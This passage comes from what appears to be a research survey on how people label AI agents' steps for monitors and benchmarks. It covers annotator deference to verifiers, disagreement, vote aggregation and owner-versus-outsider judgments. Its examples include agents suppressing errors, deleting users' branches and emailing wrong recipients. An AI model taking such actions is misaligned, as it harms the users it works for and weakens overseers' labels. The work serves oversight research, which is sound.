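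The proof concerns comparisons between whole trajectories, but leaving out the command can mislead a step annotator in the same way. Annotators who see only the log and the agent's summary will probably pass a step that suppresses errors, so they need to see the command itself.

### Explanations, process summaries and test results

Few experiments have varied what people see when they judge agents. No published experiment appears to have had people label the same agent steps after seeing different amounts of the trajectory, or with and without seeing how it ended. The closest evidence comes from studies of people judging answers and finished tasks.

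*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the effect of explanations on 125 high-school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions. Participants judged an AI model's answers to eight science and mathematics problems that were too difficult for most of them to solve. The model had answered half of the problems wrongly. The last column of the table was calculated from the published accuracy figures.

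| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this only in part, since participants who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. But the reasoning did not help them reject wrong answers; only the two-sided arguments seem to have done that. With 25 people per condition, differences of a few points could be due to chance. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI judges, which can be misled by the mere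 presence of a reasoning chain.

Annotators of agent steps can often check an explanation against a screenshot, but a plausible explanation may give them less reason to look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with a computer-use agent, each with 12 participants. In the second, participants who wrongly accepted a result often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants overall spotted 39 percent of wrong results when shown a flowchart of the process, and 65 percent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap.

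In the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record. Participants were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent using the ordinary display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. But when they wrongly accepted a result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 using the ordinary display. Annotators' stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for checking their labels, at least when the display makes them feel sure.

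Passing tests can be similarly reassuring. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made the supplied tests fail. When faulty code passed the tests, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases, although the instructions had explained that the tests covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

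A visible failure may make people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Eleven faults is a small sample, and there was no overall difference in how often participants caught silent faults before and after a visible failure. If the pattern holds for annotators, the order in which they receive trajectories could affect their labels, and a long run of successful tasks might make them miss the next misaligned step.

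### Seeing another judge's verdict

In CUAVerifierBench, Rosset and colleagues tested how an automatic verifier influences annotators. Annotators first judged each of the 106 web trajectories without seeing the verifier's verdict. They then read the verdict and the reasons for it and stated whether they agreed.

| Agreement between annotators and the verifier | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
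|---|---|---|
| Outcome, raw agreement | 79% | 91% |
| Outcome, kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Process, raw agreement | 74% | 78% |
| Process, kappa | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, or 16.6 percent. In 31 of these cases, they switched from success to failure, which matched the verifier's output. They also changed 25 process judgements, 24 of them towards the verifier's output.

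Rosset and colleagues believe that the verifier helped annotators find failures they had missed. One annotator's comments support this. In a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, the annotator trusted the agent's choice because it had set the filters correctly. The verifier flagged a cheaper listing in the filtered results. In another task, no screenshot showed the services that the agent listed for UPS locations, but the annotator had accepted them because they sounded like normal UPS services. Anyone can check such errors against the record. However, both examples come from one annotator, and Rosset and colleagues chose them to illustrate the verifier's strengths.

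Alternatively, the annotators may have deferred to the verifier. They might have assumed that it had detected something they missed, or found it easier to agree than to search a long record again. The direction of the changes doesn't show which explanation is right, because the verifier was much stricter than the annotators. Its published error rates imply that it passed only about 15 of the 106 runs, while the annotators' majority vote passed about 30. Most disagreements were therefore about runs that the verifier had failed, so annotators who deferred to it would also have switched mainly from success to failure.

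The annotators did not always defer to the verifier. The same error rates imply that the verifier failed 18 or 19 of the runs that the majority had passed, and that the majority still passed about six of those runs after reading the verifier's reasons. The verifier also passed about four runs that the majority had failed, and there the annotators barely changed their labels. This difference fits the first explanation somewhat better, since a failure verdict usually comes with a defect that annotators can check. But four runs is a very small sample, and people may also find criticism more persuasive than praise.

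Agreement between the annotators also does not show whether they were correcting errors or deferring. On outcomes, their raw agreement rose by three points, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because the share of success labels dropped from about 39 to 25 percent (calculated from the published figures). Either correction or deference could have caused that drop.

As with the labels that AI models suggested to Fan and colleagues' annotators, a better test needs runs where the researchers already know the right answer, for example because they inserted the error. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used such a mixture of sound and deliberately altered reasoning with 50 participants. For agents, the test could work as follows:

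1. Annotators label each run alone.
2. They then see a verdict that is right for some runs and wrong for others, assigned at random, with equally detailed reasons.
3. A control group reviews the same runs a second time without any verdict, since some people would change their minds anyway.

If annotators adopted 60 percent of the correct verdicts that contradicted their own and 55 percent of the wrong ones, they would mostly be deferring. If they adopted only 10 percent of the wrong ones, they would be checking the reasons. Giving some annotators the verdict without reasons would show how much the reasons add to the verdict's influence.

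Until someone runs such a test, labels from before and after the verdict should stay separate. Rosset and colleagues' main comparison uses the labels from after it. The verifier's kappa with those outcome labels is 0.58, which they describe as about as good as agreement between humans. The verifier's kappa with the outcome labels annotators gave on their own was 0.39, well below the annotators' 0.57 with each other. For process labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.43 and the annotators' was 0.45.

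### Labels for a monitor and labels for review

Monitoring an agent and reviewing an incident need different labels, because a monitor has to judge an action before it runs, while a reviewer can look at everything that followed.

| | Label for a monitor | Label for later review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should this action go ahead, given what is known now? | Did this action turn out to be something the user would not want? |
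| What annotators see | The instruction, earlier steps, current screen and proposed action | The whole trajectory and its consequences |
| Main weakness | Annotators may predict the consequences wrongly | Annotators may blame the agent for bad luck |

Scoring a monitor against labels made with hindsight can make a good monitor look bad. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder in 100 cases that look identical beforehand, and 30 of the users turn out to have needed the files. A reviewer who knows this would label 30 deletions misaligned and 70 aligned. The monitor can't tell the cases apart, so it would get its highest accuracy, 70 percent, by passing every deletion. But if a missed deletion is four times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any action with a risk above 20 percent. Each deletion has a 30 percent risk, so the monitor should flag all 100, which would lower its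 accuracy to 30 percent.

Review labels can still help train a monitor. Over the 100 cases, the average label gives a risk of about 30 percent, which an annotator looking at one case might not know. A developer could train the monitor to estimate that risk and then set the flagging threshold separately.

Annotators can label a step both before and after seeing its outcome in one session, as long as they lock the first label before the outcome is shown. If an annotator changes the label after learning that a command deletes files permanently, the change suggests they didn't know enough about the command. An annotator who changes it only because a user complained may be showing outcome bias, or the complaint may have revealed a limit that the instruction didn't state.

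A monitor's label also needs more than two options. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' agent asks for approval before irreversible actions, and several participants wanted to suggest an alternative rather than only accept or reject. For the branch deletion, an annotator who cannot see what happens next could reasonably choose "ask the user whether to include remote branches". A choice between "aligned" and "misaligned" would leave out that suggestion, which is the most useful part of the judgement.

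## Why annotators disagree, and what to do with the disagreement

Two annotators who read the same trajectory under the same guideline will still label some steps differently. Researchers usually respond by taking a vote, asking the annotators to talk it over or discarding the step. Whether any of these helps depends on why the annotators disagreed. Most research on the causes comes from language tasks, where some studies have collected dozens of labels for each item.

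### Four sources of disagreement

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as lapses of attention, from human label variation, where annotators give their best judgement and still differ because the item is ambiguous, they are unsure, or more than one answer is plausible. A finer division is useful for agent steps.

| Source | Agent step | What would settle it |
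|---|---|---|
| A slip | The agent emails a price quote to a client and copies in a competitor. One annotator overlooks the second address. | A second look |
| An unclear guideline | The agent accepts all cookies to get past a banner. The guideline doesn't mention small side effects. | A clearer rule |
| A request with several readings | The user asks the agent to send a report "to the team". The agent uses a mailing list that includes contractors. | Asking the user |
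| Different standards | The agent searches the user's private messages for a delivery address. One annotator wants explicit permission for that and the other doesn't. | A common standard |

Asking the user would also settle the case of the private messages, but the same two annotators would disagree again on the next trajectory.

Each cause of disagreement shows up differently in the data. A slip should disappear when the same person labels the step again. An unclear guideline produces disagreement about one type of step, whoever labels it. An ambiguous request divides annotators who otherwise agree, while a stricter annotator flags more steps than the others across the dataset. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports a pattern like this last one in a language dataset whose four annotators differed in how often they used each label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026)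 uses the same dataset to estimate separately how difficult each item is and how the annotators consistently differ.

### Disagreement that more labels do not remove

If disagreement were only noise, enough labels would average it out. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fifty people rated each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. Removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

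For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and used the rest to fit two models. One assumed that all ratings scatter around a single value, and the other allowed several clusters. The second model predicted the unseen ratings better overall. About 20 percent of pairs had a second cluster containing more than a fifth of the ratings. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. An average would fall between the two groups and describe neither. Most pairs, however, had a single cluster, so averaging suits them.

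Raters disagreed more when they saw more context. On a separate set of items, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for full sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Most raters agreed that boating may or may not involve a picnic, but they disagreed after reading a paragraph about boats on a particular canal. Longer texts are also more tiring, which could explain some of the increase. Annotators who see more of an agent's trajectory may likewise disagree more, even if the extra information makes their labels more accurate.

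Annotators can keep disagreeing even when only one label is correct. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports this for a language task in which typically only one label was correct, and attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. An annotator who has never shared code with colleagues may have the same difficulty when judging a step that deletes remote branches, because it doesn't occur to them that somebody else might be using one.

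### Whether there is one correct label

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) makes the best-known case against assuming that each item has a single correct label. Annotators were asked which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence said that patients given a certain contrast agent showed signs of a disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect", and either is a reasonable reading.

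Aroyo and Welty also question whether experts give better labels. Their medical experts agreed with one another on only 30 percent of sentences. Across all relations, the experts' accuracy was 0.79 and the crowd's was 0.81. Experts were more likely than the crowd to mark a relation they knew to be true even though the sentence did not state it. An experienced programmer could make a similar mistake by approving a command because most developers would want it, without checking whether this user asked for it.

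One study found that more precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because the rules forced annotators into choices they might not think valid. For agent steps, whether a more precise rule helps depends on why annotators disagree. If they disagree because the guidelines don't say how to judge a step that accepts or rejects cookies, a rule would fill a real gap. If they disagree about whether a user's "team" includes contractors, a rule that it always does would make them agree, but their judgments could be wrong for users who meant only employees.

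Annotators can have good reasons for both labels, and one label can still be wrong. The user who asked for the report to go to the team either wanted the contractors to have it or didn't, though some users may not have thought about it. So Aroyo and Welty go too far, at least for judgements of intent, when they say that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025, and they criticise the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise. With step labels, it would also be a mistake to treat a split as proof that either label is acceptable.

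### Asking annotators for reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, developed a way to separate errors from valid variation. Four annotators labelled 500 inference items. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, for a total of 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each reason made sense for its label. They saw their own reasons mixed in with the others, all without names. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

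In one item, the text says that a newspaper price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and annotators judge whether it follows that the price can be as much as $5. One annotator answered that it does, but all four annotators later rejected the reason given. Another answered that the text rules it out, since it says 5 or 6 cents. That annotator later rejected this reason, but two of the others accepted it. The study's definition still counts the second annotator's label as an error.

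Annotators stood by 88.6 percent of their reasons. Removing the rest raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Items still had an average of 1.5 different labels, so carelessness does not explain much of the disagreement. Alpha reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, partly because this procedure removes labels that other people reject. The items came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary data should contain less variation.

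An annotator who rejects an earlier reason may have noticed a mistake or changed their mind after reading the other reasons. Either way, the reasons make a disagreement easier to investigate. Suppose one annotator objects to the mailing list because contractors are on it, and another approves because the user called that list "the team" earlier in the conversation. A third person can check the conversation. *TRAJDEBUG* required written explanations from its annotators for this purpose, and *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) describes two language datasets that keep annotators' detailed comments beside their labels. Reasons help less when annotators share a misreading, because they will all sincerely defend the wrong label.

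### Disagreement about what a good answer is

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied a task closer to judging an AI system's behaviour, in which several people compared pairs of chatbot answers to the same request. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs with only slight preferences. The researchers examined samples of the disagreements by hand to find the causes.

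| Cause, with some pairs having several | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer, which people missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

These percentages are rough, because kappa was just under 0.6 when three of the researchers assigned causes independently. Preferences about length and format matter little when annotators are judging a click or a command. Ambiguous requests, which played a part in about a fifth of the disagreements, matter more.

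The study also shows that requiring a grader to pick a winner can penalize clarifying questions. In a benchmark where an AI model grades chatbot answers, the researchers found six cases where a chatbot responded to an unclear request by asking what the user meant. The grader chose another answer in five of them. An agent that asked whether "old branches" included remote ones could lose points in the same way.

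### What a majority vote can fix

A vote works well against slips. If three annotators are each right 85 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 ≈ 0.94

The gain depends on annotators making independent mistakes. Suppose instead that each annotator is still right 85 percent of the time, but they all misread the same 10 percent of steps and make their other mistakes independently.

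| Annotators' mistakes | Two annotators agree | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 74.5% | 93.9% | 97.3% |
| Same misreading on 10% of steps | 90.6% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| All shared | 100% | 85% | 85% |

With the shared misreading, adding annotators cannot raise the vote's accuracy above 90 percent. If annotators share all their mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single annotator. Agreement rises down the table while the vote's accuracy falls, so a developer who chose the annotators with the highest agreement would get the worst labels.

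### Estimating each annotator's errors

A simple vote gives a careful annotator the same weight as a careless one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. They had patient records in mind, but the method carries over to step labels:

1. Start with a provisional answer for each step, such as the share of annotators who flagged it.
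2. Treat those answers as true, and estimate how common misaligned steps are, how often each annotator catches them, and how often each flags an aligned step.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each step is misaligned.
4. Repeat the second and third stages until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method concludes that 10 percent of steps are misaligned. Anna catches 90 percent of them, while Ben and Carla each catch 40 percent, and all three wrongly flag 2 percent of aligned steps. Anna flags a step and the other two pass it. The odds that it is misaligned are:

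(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.02) × (0.6 / 0.98)² ≈ 1.9

That is a probability of about 65 percent, so the method accepts Anna's label, although a majority vote would reject it. Ben and Carla miss so much that their not flagging the step is only weak evidence against her label.

The standard model assumes that every step has one true label and that annotators make mistakes independently. If Ben and Carla share a misreading of what users want, the model counts their agreement as evidence that they are right and may estimate a higher error rate for Anna, who disagrees with them. It also assumes that each annotator's error rates are the same on every step, so it cannot represent someone who is good at spotting planted commands but poor at judging privacy. Including a few steps whose labels the users themselves have confirmed would help correct both problems.

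### Adjudication and its limits

Adjudication can use information that would be lost in a vote, such as an address that only one annotator noticed. But it can also turn real uncertainty into a confident label. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students looked for the step at which an agent's task first went wrong. When two of them labelled the same trajectory, they chose the same step 40.3 percent of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1 percent of the time. A final review excluded only 60 of 1,200 trajectories, for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support, so many of the contested cases probably stayed in.

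Discarding contested items, as ProcessBench did, can remove important cases. Shang and colleagues removed scenarios without a clear user request, but those are the ones where an agent most needs to ask the user what they want. In VariErr, annotators anonymously review one another's reasons, which lets them correct slips without having to reach a consensus. Researchers can then keep the disagreement that remains.

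### Keeping the labels apart

Plank recommends publishing every annotator's labels, even if only for part of a dataset. Developers can then use them in two ways.

One is to train on a label distribution, also known as a soft label. If 3 of 10 annotators flag a step, the target is 0.3 instead of "aligned". For a target q and a model's prediction p, a common training loss is:

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

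The loss is lowest when the model's prediction p equals the label q, so with q at 0.3 the model learns to predict 0.3. With the majority label, q is 0, and the model learns to predict 0, as it would for a step that no annotator questioned.

Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea on their preference data by measuring how well reward models could tell contested pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary models, which give each answer a single score, reached 0.40 to 0.49. Models that predicted a spread of scores, trained with the researchers' own methods, reached 0.58 to 0.65. The better of these also predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as the ordinary models did. However, a score of 0.65 still leaves many contested pairs undetected.

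The other approach is to predict each annotator's labels separately. A distribution does not show whether a step got three flags because the request was unclear or because three of the ten annotators are strict. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on a competition that compared the two approaches on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. Of the fifteen teams that submitted predictions, the three best overall predicted each annotator's labels first and then combined them into a distribution. One of these teams, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, made its predictions by showing a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels.

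Predicting individual annotators' labels was much harder when there were many annotators. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators, only the winning team clearly beat the strategy of always guessing the most common label. On the inference data, which had four, the best error rate was 12 percent, compared with 35 percent for that strategy, though the leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations. Everyone in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for a new annotator. An agent's developer would often face that problem with a new user.

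### When the system needs one answer

One objection to keeping the full distribution of labels is that people often need a single answer. A monitor must either let the agent send the report or stop it, a benchmark needs an answer key, and training usually needs a single number. A guideline that specifies one reading also gives developers a standard they can explain and check, whereas a distribution may preserve careless labels alongside thoughtful ones.

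Developers can still make decisions from a distribution of labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue for passing the uncertainty on, so that whoever uses the labels can decide how to handle it. Suppose 3 of 10 annotators flag the email to the mailing list. A majority vote would pass it for every purpose. With the distribution, developers can apply different thresholds to the same labels. One who considers a missed harm much worse than a false alarm might set the threshold at 20 percent and stop the email. Another, whose agent only saves drafts, might use 50 percent and let it through.

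This works only if the share of annotators who flag a step is a fair estimate of the risk that the user would object, and it may not be. Suppose the guideline tells annotators to flag a step when they think that risk is above 50 percent, and all ten put it at 40 percent. Nobody flags the step, so the recorded share is zero, although everyone saw a substantial risk. Asking annotators for a probability on doubtful steps would avoid this, provided that someone checks those probabilities against what users say.

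A reliable distribution also needs many labels. If 20 percent of all potential annotators would object to a step, a panel of three has a 51 percent chance of containing none of them. With 15 annotators, the chance is under 4 percent. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, 15 was the smallest number at which the distribution stabilized, though they expected that number to vary between tasks. Having 15 experts label every step of MP-Bench would have taken more than 1,700 hours. It would be more practical to start with two or three annotators and add more only where they disagree or where a mistake would be hard to undo. That would still miss some contested steps on which the first annotators happened to agree.

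Some developers may prefer a cautious rule like the one Zhang and colleagues mention for chatbots, which is to refuse if anyone thinks complying is unsafe. This rule gets stricter as the panel grows, because each added annotator is another chance for a false flag, just as each added step in a run is.

### Flipping labels on purpose

How much label errors matter depends partly on the type of reward model a developer trains. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each label within them. They then trained two types of step-level reward model on these labels and tested how well each could tell whether solutions to grade-school problems reached the right answer.

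The first type scores each step and judges the whole solution by its lowest score. It was highly sensitive to the flipped labels. The second type writes out a check of each step before giving its verdict, and it was much less affected. Lee and colleagues note that this fits earlier reports that random label noise can even act as a useful constraint when language models learn mathematics.

If a model judges a solution by its lowest step score, one wrongly low score is enough to make it reject a correct solution. These models also train only on the steps up to the first one labelled incorrect, so wrongly labelling step 3 of a correct ten-step solution as incorrect removes the seven good labels after it from the training data.

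When data has many wrong labels, Lee and colleagues recommend reward models that score only the outcome. In mathematics, an answer key can supply the outcome label. For agents, the advice applies best when a program can check the result, because people also disagree about outcomes, as they did in CUAVerifierBench.

Randomly flipped labels resemble careless mistakes more than shared misreadings, which follow a pattern that a model can learn. A model's robustness to random flips is therefore weak evidence that it would be robust to shared misreadings. A closer test for agents would flip only the labels on steps that follow a vague request, and flip them all in the same direction.

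## Whether outside annotators match the user who gave the task

Annotators who label an agent's steps are rarely the person who gave the task, so when they say that a step serves the user's intent, they are predicting what the user would say. Web search researchers have long used a similar substitute, testing search engines by paying people to judge whether documents are relevant to queries they seldom wrote themselves. Several studies have compared these people's judgments with those of the people who wrote the queries.

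### Searchers and their stand-ins

In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared three groups of judges. "Gold" judges had written the search topics and were experts in the task behind them. "Silver" judges were experts who had not written the topics, and "bronze" judges were neither authors nor experts. Agreement between the groups was low, and Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be able to replace the others. Chouldechova and Mease (2013) add, in a review in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, that gold judges agreed more with silver judges than with bronze ones.

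Expertise therefore seems to make up for part of what an outsider lacks. An experienced programmer who labels a coding agent's steps is like a silver judge. They know what a command to delete branches will do, but still have to guess which branches the user meant.

In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023), seven researchers wrote 50 search topics based on their own interests, then judged 10,333 documents as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant. Two outsiders also judged each document, one from a group of five people at a Japanese university and one from a group of five professional labellers in China. The outsiders could read a sentence in which the topic's author explained what they wanted to know.

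Sakai and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. The task authors' average kappa was about 0.44 with the university group and between 0.46 and 0.53 with the professionals. The two outsiders had a kappa of 0.46 with each other. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the outsiders agreed with the task author about as well as with each other.

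However, the published counts also show how often the outsiders agreed with each other but not with the author. The table treats "relevant" and "highly relevant" as one label.

| Verdicts of the two outsiders | Documents | Share that the author called relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Both said relevant | 3,078 | 71% |
| One said relevant | 2,355 | 32% |
| Both said not relevant | 4,900 | 5% |

The outsiders agreed with each other on 7,978 documents, and the author disagreed with them on 1,130 of those (14 percent). In most of these cases, the outsiders accepted the document and the author rejected it. If step labels followed the same pattern, annotators' judgments would be less reliable when two of them passed a step than when two flagged one, because outsiders would tend to be too generous. But nobody has shown that step labels follow this pattern, and a guideline that tells annotators to flag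 doubtful steps could reverse it.

### When the owner was wrong

The people who wrote the topics were not always right either. Sakai and colleagues re-examined 218 documents that the topic writer had rejected but both outsiders had accepted, with at least one outsider rating each highly relevant. On a second look, the topic writers accepted 46.8 percent of them. They often noted that they didn't know how they had missed a document the first time.

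The topic authors knew that the outsiders had accepted these documents, which may have made them read more carefully or more generously. They also had only about ten documents per topic to check, instead of about 200. Still, some of the outsiders' apparent errors were clearly the topic authors' own mistakes. The topic authors rechecked the other 116 documents and still disagreed with both outsiders.

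When a user rejects an agent's step and an annotator accepts it, the user may have misread a command that the annotator read correctly. A second look at the disputed step would help show whether the user made a mistake.

### How much knowing your own query helps

Chouldechova and Mease tested whether query owners, the people who originally issued the queries, judge search results more accurately than outsiders, not just differently. A large pool of paid assessors picked 23,530 queries from their own search histories. For each query, the owner and five other people from the pool saw two sets of ten search results side by side and chose the set they would prefer if they had issued the query. Because the same people served as owners for some queries and outsiders for others, differences in skill cannot explain any gap between owners and outsiders.

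In five of the six experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set of results worse, for example by moving lower-ranked results up. In another case, they removed the third word of the query, so "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" lost "Mastercard". Owners preferred the better set more strongly than non-owners did in all five, though in two the difference could have been due to chance.

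Owners scored between 0.003 and 0.049 higher than outsiders on a scale from −1 (everyone picks the worse set) to +1 (everyone picks the better one). Gaps this small matter when the effect being tested is also small, because the number of assessors needed to detect it is proportional to 1 / (average score)².

| How the worse set was made | Outsiders needed | Owners needed |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower-ranked results | 24 | 19 |
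| Two pairs of results swapped | 322 | 191 |
| Two lower-ranked results inserted near the top | 60 | 60 |
| One lower-ranked result inserted in the middle | 1,545 | 1,381 |
| Third word of the query removed | 43 | 24 |

Owners had one of their largest advantages when a query word was missing, probably because they remembered why they had included it. An agent's user likewise knows why the instruction says "local" or names a particular booking site, while an annotator may treat these details as incidental.

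In these experiments, the "better" set of results is the one that is better for the average searcher. An owner with an unusual need could rightly prefer the other set and still be counted as wrong, so the experiments may understate how much owners know.

### Why rankings can survive disagreement

Many developers use labels only to find the best of several agents, and individual mistakes may cancel out in that comparison. Voorhees tested this for search engines in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). The person who wrote each topic judged a pool of documents, and two other assessors judged a sample of it again. NIST, the US standards institute where Voorhees worked, used 14 assessors for one of the study's two collections.

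*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeats Voorhees's work and gives her main figures. The documents that all assessors called relevant made up 36 percent of those that any of them did (an overlap of 0.36). But the rankings of search engines based on different assessors' labels had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.890. If there were no ties, that means two rankings put about 94 or 95 percent of pairs of engines in the same order.

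Parry and colleagues had eight academics relabel a newer collection, two per query. This time the queries had no written descriptions of what the searcher wanted. Overlap fell to 0.15, yet the correlation between rankings was 0.897. The lower overlap probably reflects the missing descriptions, along with differences in the documents and the rating scale. It doesn't measure how well outsiders match a searcher, because the original judges had not written the queries either.

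Stable rankings are reassuring for agent benchmarks only if the annotators' mistakes affect all agents about equally. If annotators wrongly accept the deletion of remote branches, and only one agent tends to delete them, that agent will score too high however many tasks the benchmark contains. Bailey and colleagues found small but consistent changes in rankings when they replaced gold judges with bronze ones, and some engines in the study by Parry and colleagues fell substantially under the new labels.

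Parry and colleagues also scored their annotators as if they were search engines. The annotators scored about 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match with the original labels, and the best search engines scored 0.78 to 0.80. The researchers suspect that an engine scoring above 0.81 would be fitting one judge's tastes. Similarly, if a monitor matches one annotator's step labels more closely than a second careful annotator can, it may have learned the first annotator's habits rather than what users want.

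None of this helps a monitor that has to allow or block a single deletion of a user's branches, because neither the monitor nor the user can average out a mistake in that decision over 50 topics.

Research on spoken dialogue comes closer to judging single steps. Schmitt and Ultes compared experts' and users' ratings of each exchange between a caller and an automated system, and found that the two were related but did not always match. These ratings measure how well the conversation is going, which is not quite the same as whether an exchange serves the caller's intent. A caller may be annoyed by a necessary question, or pleased with an exchange in which the system got the destination wrong without the caller noticing.

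### What one user prefers and what anyone would accept

In *Quick on the Uptake*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built MobileIAR, a dataset of phone tasks that separates a user's personal preference from general correctness. In the first of two main rounds, people carried out instructions on their own phones, and the researchers encouraged them to do so in the way they preferred. The action the user took at each step became the preferred action. In the second, groups of three annotators worked through every step from scratch and listed all the actions that could correctly advance the task.

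Suppose a user asks an agent to order dinner and always orders from a nearby restaurant that serves spicy food. The preferred action is to tap that restaurant, but the annotators' list might include every restaurant on the screen, because any of them would provide dinner. An agent that taps a pizzeria would then be correct according to the list, even though this user would not have chosen it.

Wu and colleagues report two scores for each agent. The step success rate is the share of the agent's actions that appear anywhere on the annotators' list, and the intention alignment rate is the share that match the user's preferred action.

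| Model and users | On the annotators' list | Matches the user's action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English-speaking | 36.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o, Chinese-speaking | 37.2% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO, English-speaking | 42.2% | 33.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO, Chinese-speaking | 44.3% | 36.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro, English-speaking | 39.8% | 40.6% |
| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro, Chinese-speaking | 42.4% | 32.2% |

These models are small or old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The gap between the columns is more useful. For GPT-4o, the gap is about six percentage points, so at least one in six of its actions that annotators would accept was not the one the user preferred.

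OS-Atlas has the opposite result for English-speaking users, matching the user's own action more often than it matches any action on the annotators' list. This should be impossible if the list always includes the user's action, because every match with the user would also count as a match with the list. If the two scores cover the same steps and use the same matching rules, the three annotators, who tried to list every correct action, must have left out the user's action on at least 0.8 percent of steps.

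Information about the user's habits sometimes narrows the gap. Wu and colleagues gave the agents a tool that learns from a user's earlier tasks and rewrites each new instruction to reflect them. For Chinese-speaking users, it raised GPT-4o's match with the user from 31.1 to 46.3 percent and its success rate from 37.2 to 49.3 percent, which halved the gap between the two. For English-speaking users, both scores rose but the gap hardly changed. Annotators might also predict a user better after reading that user's earlier tasks, although the study did not test this.

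Neither score alone is a good label for a step. Requiring the user's preferred action is too strict, since most people who like spicy food would still accept a pizza. The annotators' list can be too lenient, because a user with an allergy may need to avoid a restaurant that looks fine to everyone else. A useful third question would be which of the listed actions this user would object to.

Only nine of the dataset's 40 users are real people. A language model created the other 31 by recombining and rewriting the nine people's tasks. Asking people to show off their preferences also probably made them differ more from one another than they do in ordinary use.

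### What an approval is worth

Many deployed agents ask permission before they act, so real users produce a huge number of verdicts. In practice, an approval carries little information as a step label, even though it comes from the person who gave the task, at the moment of the step.

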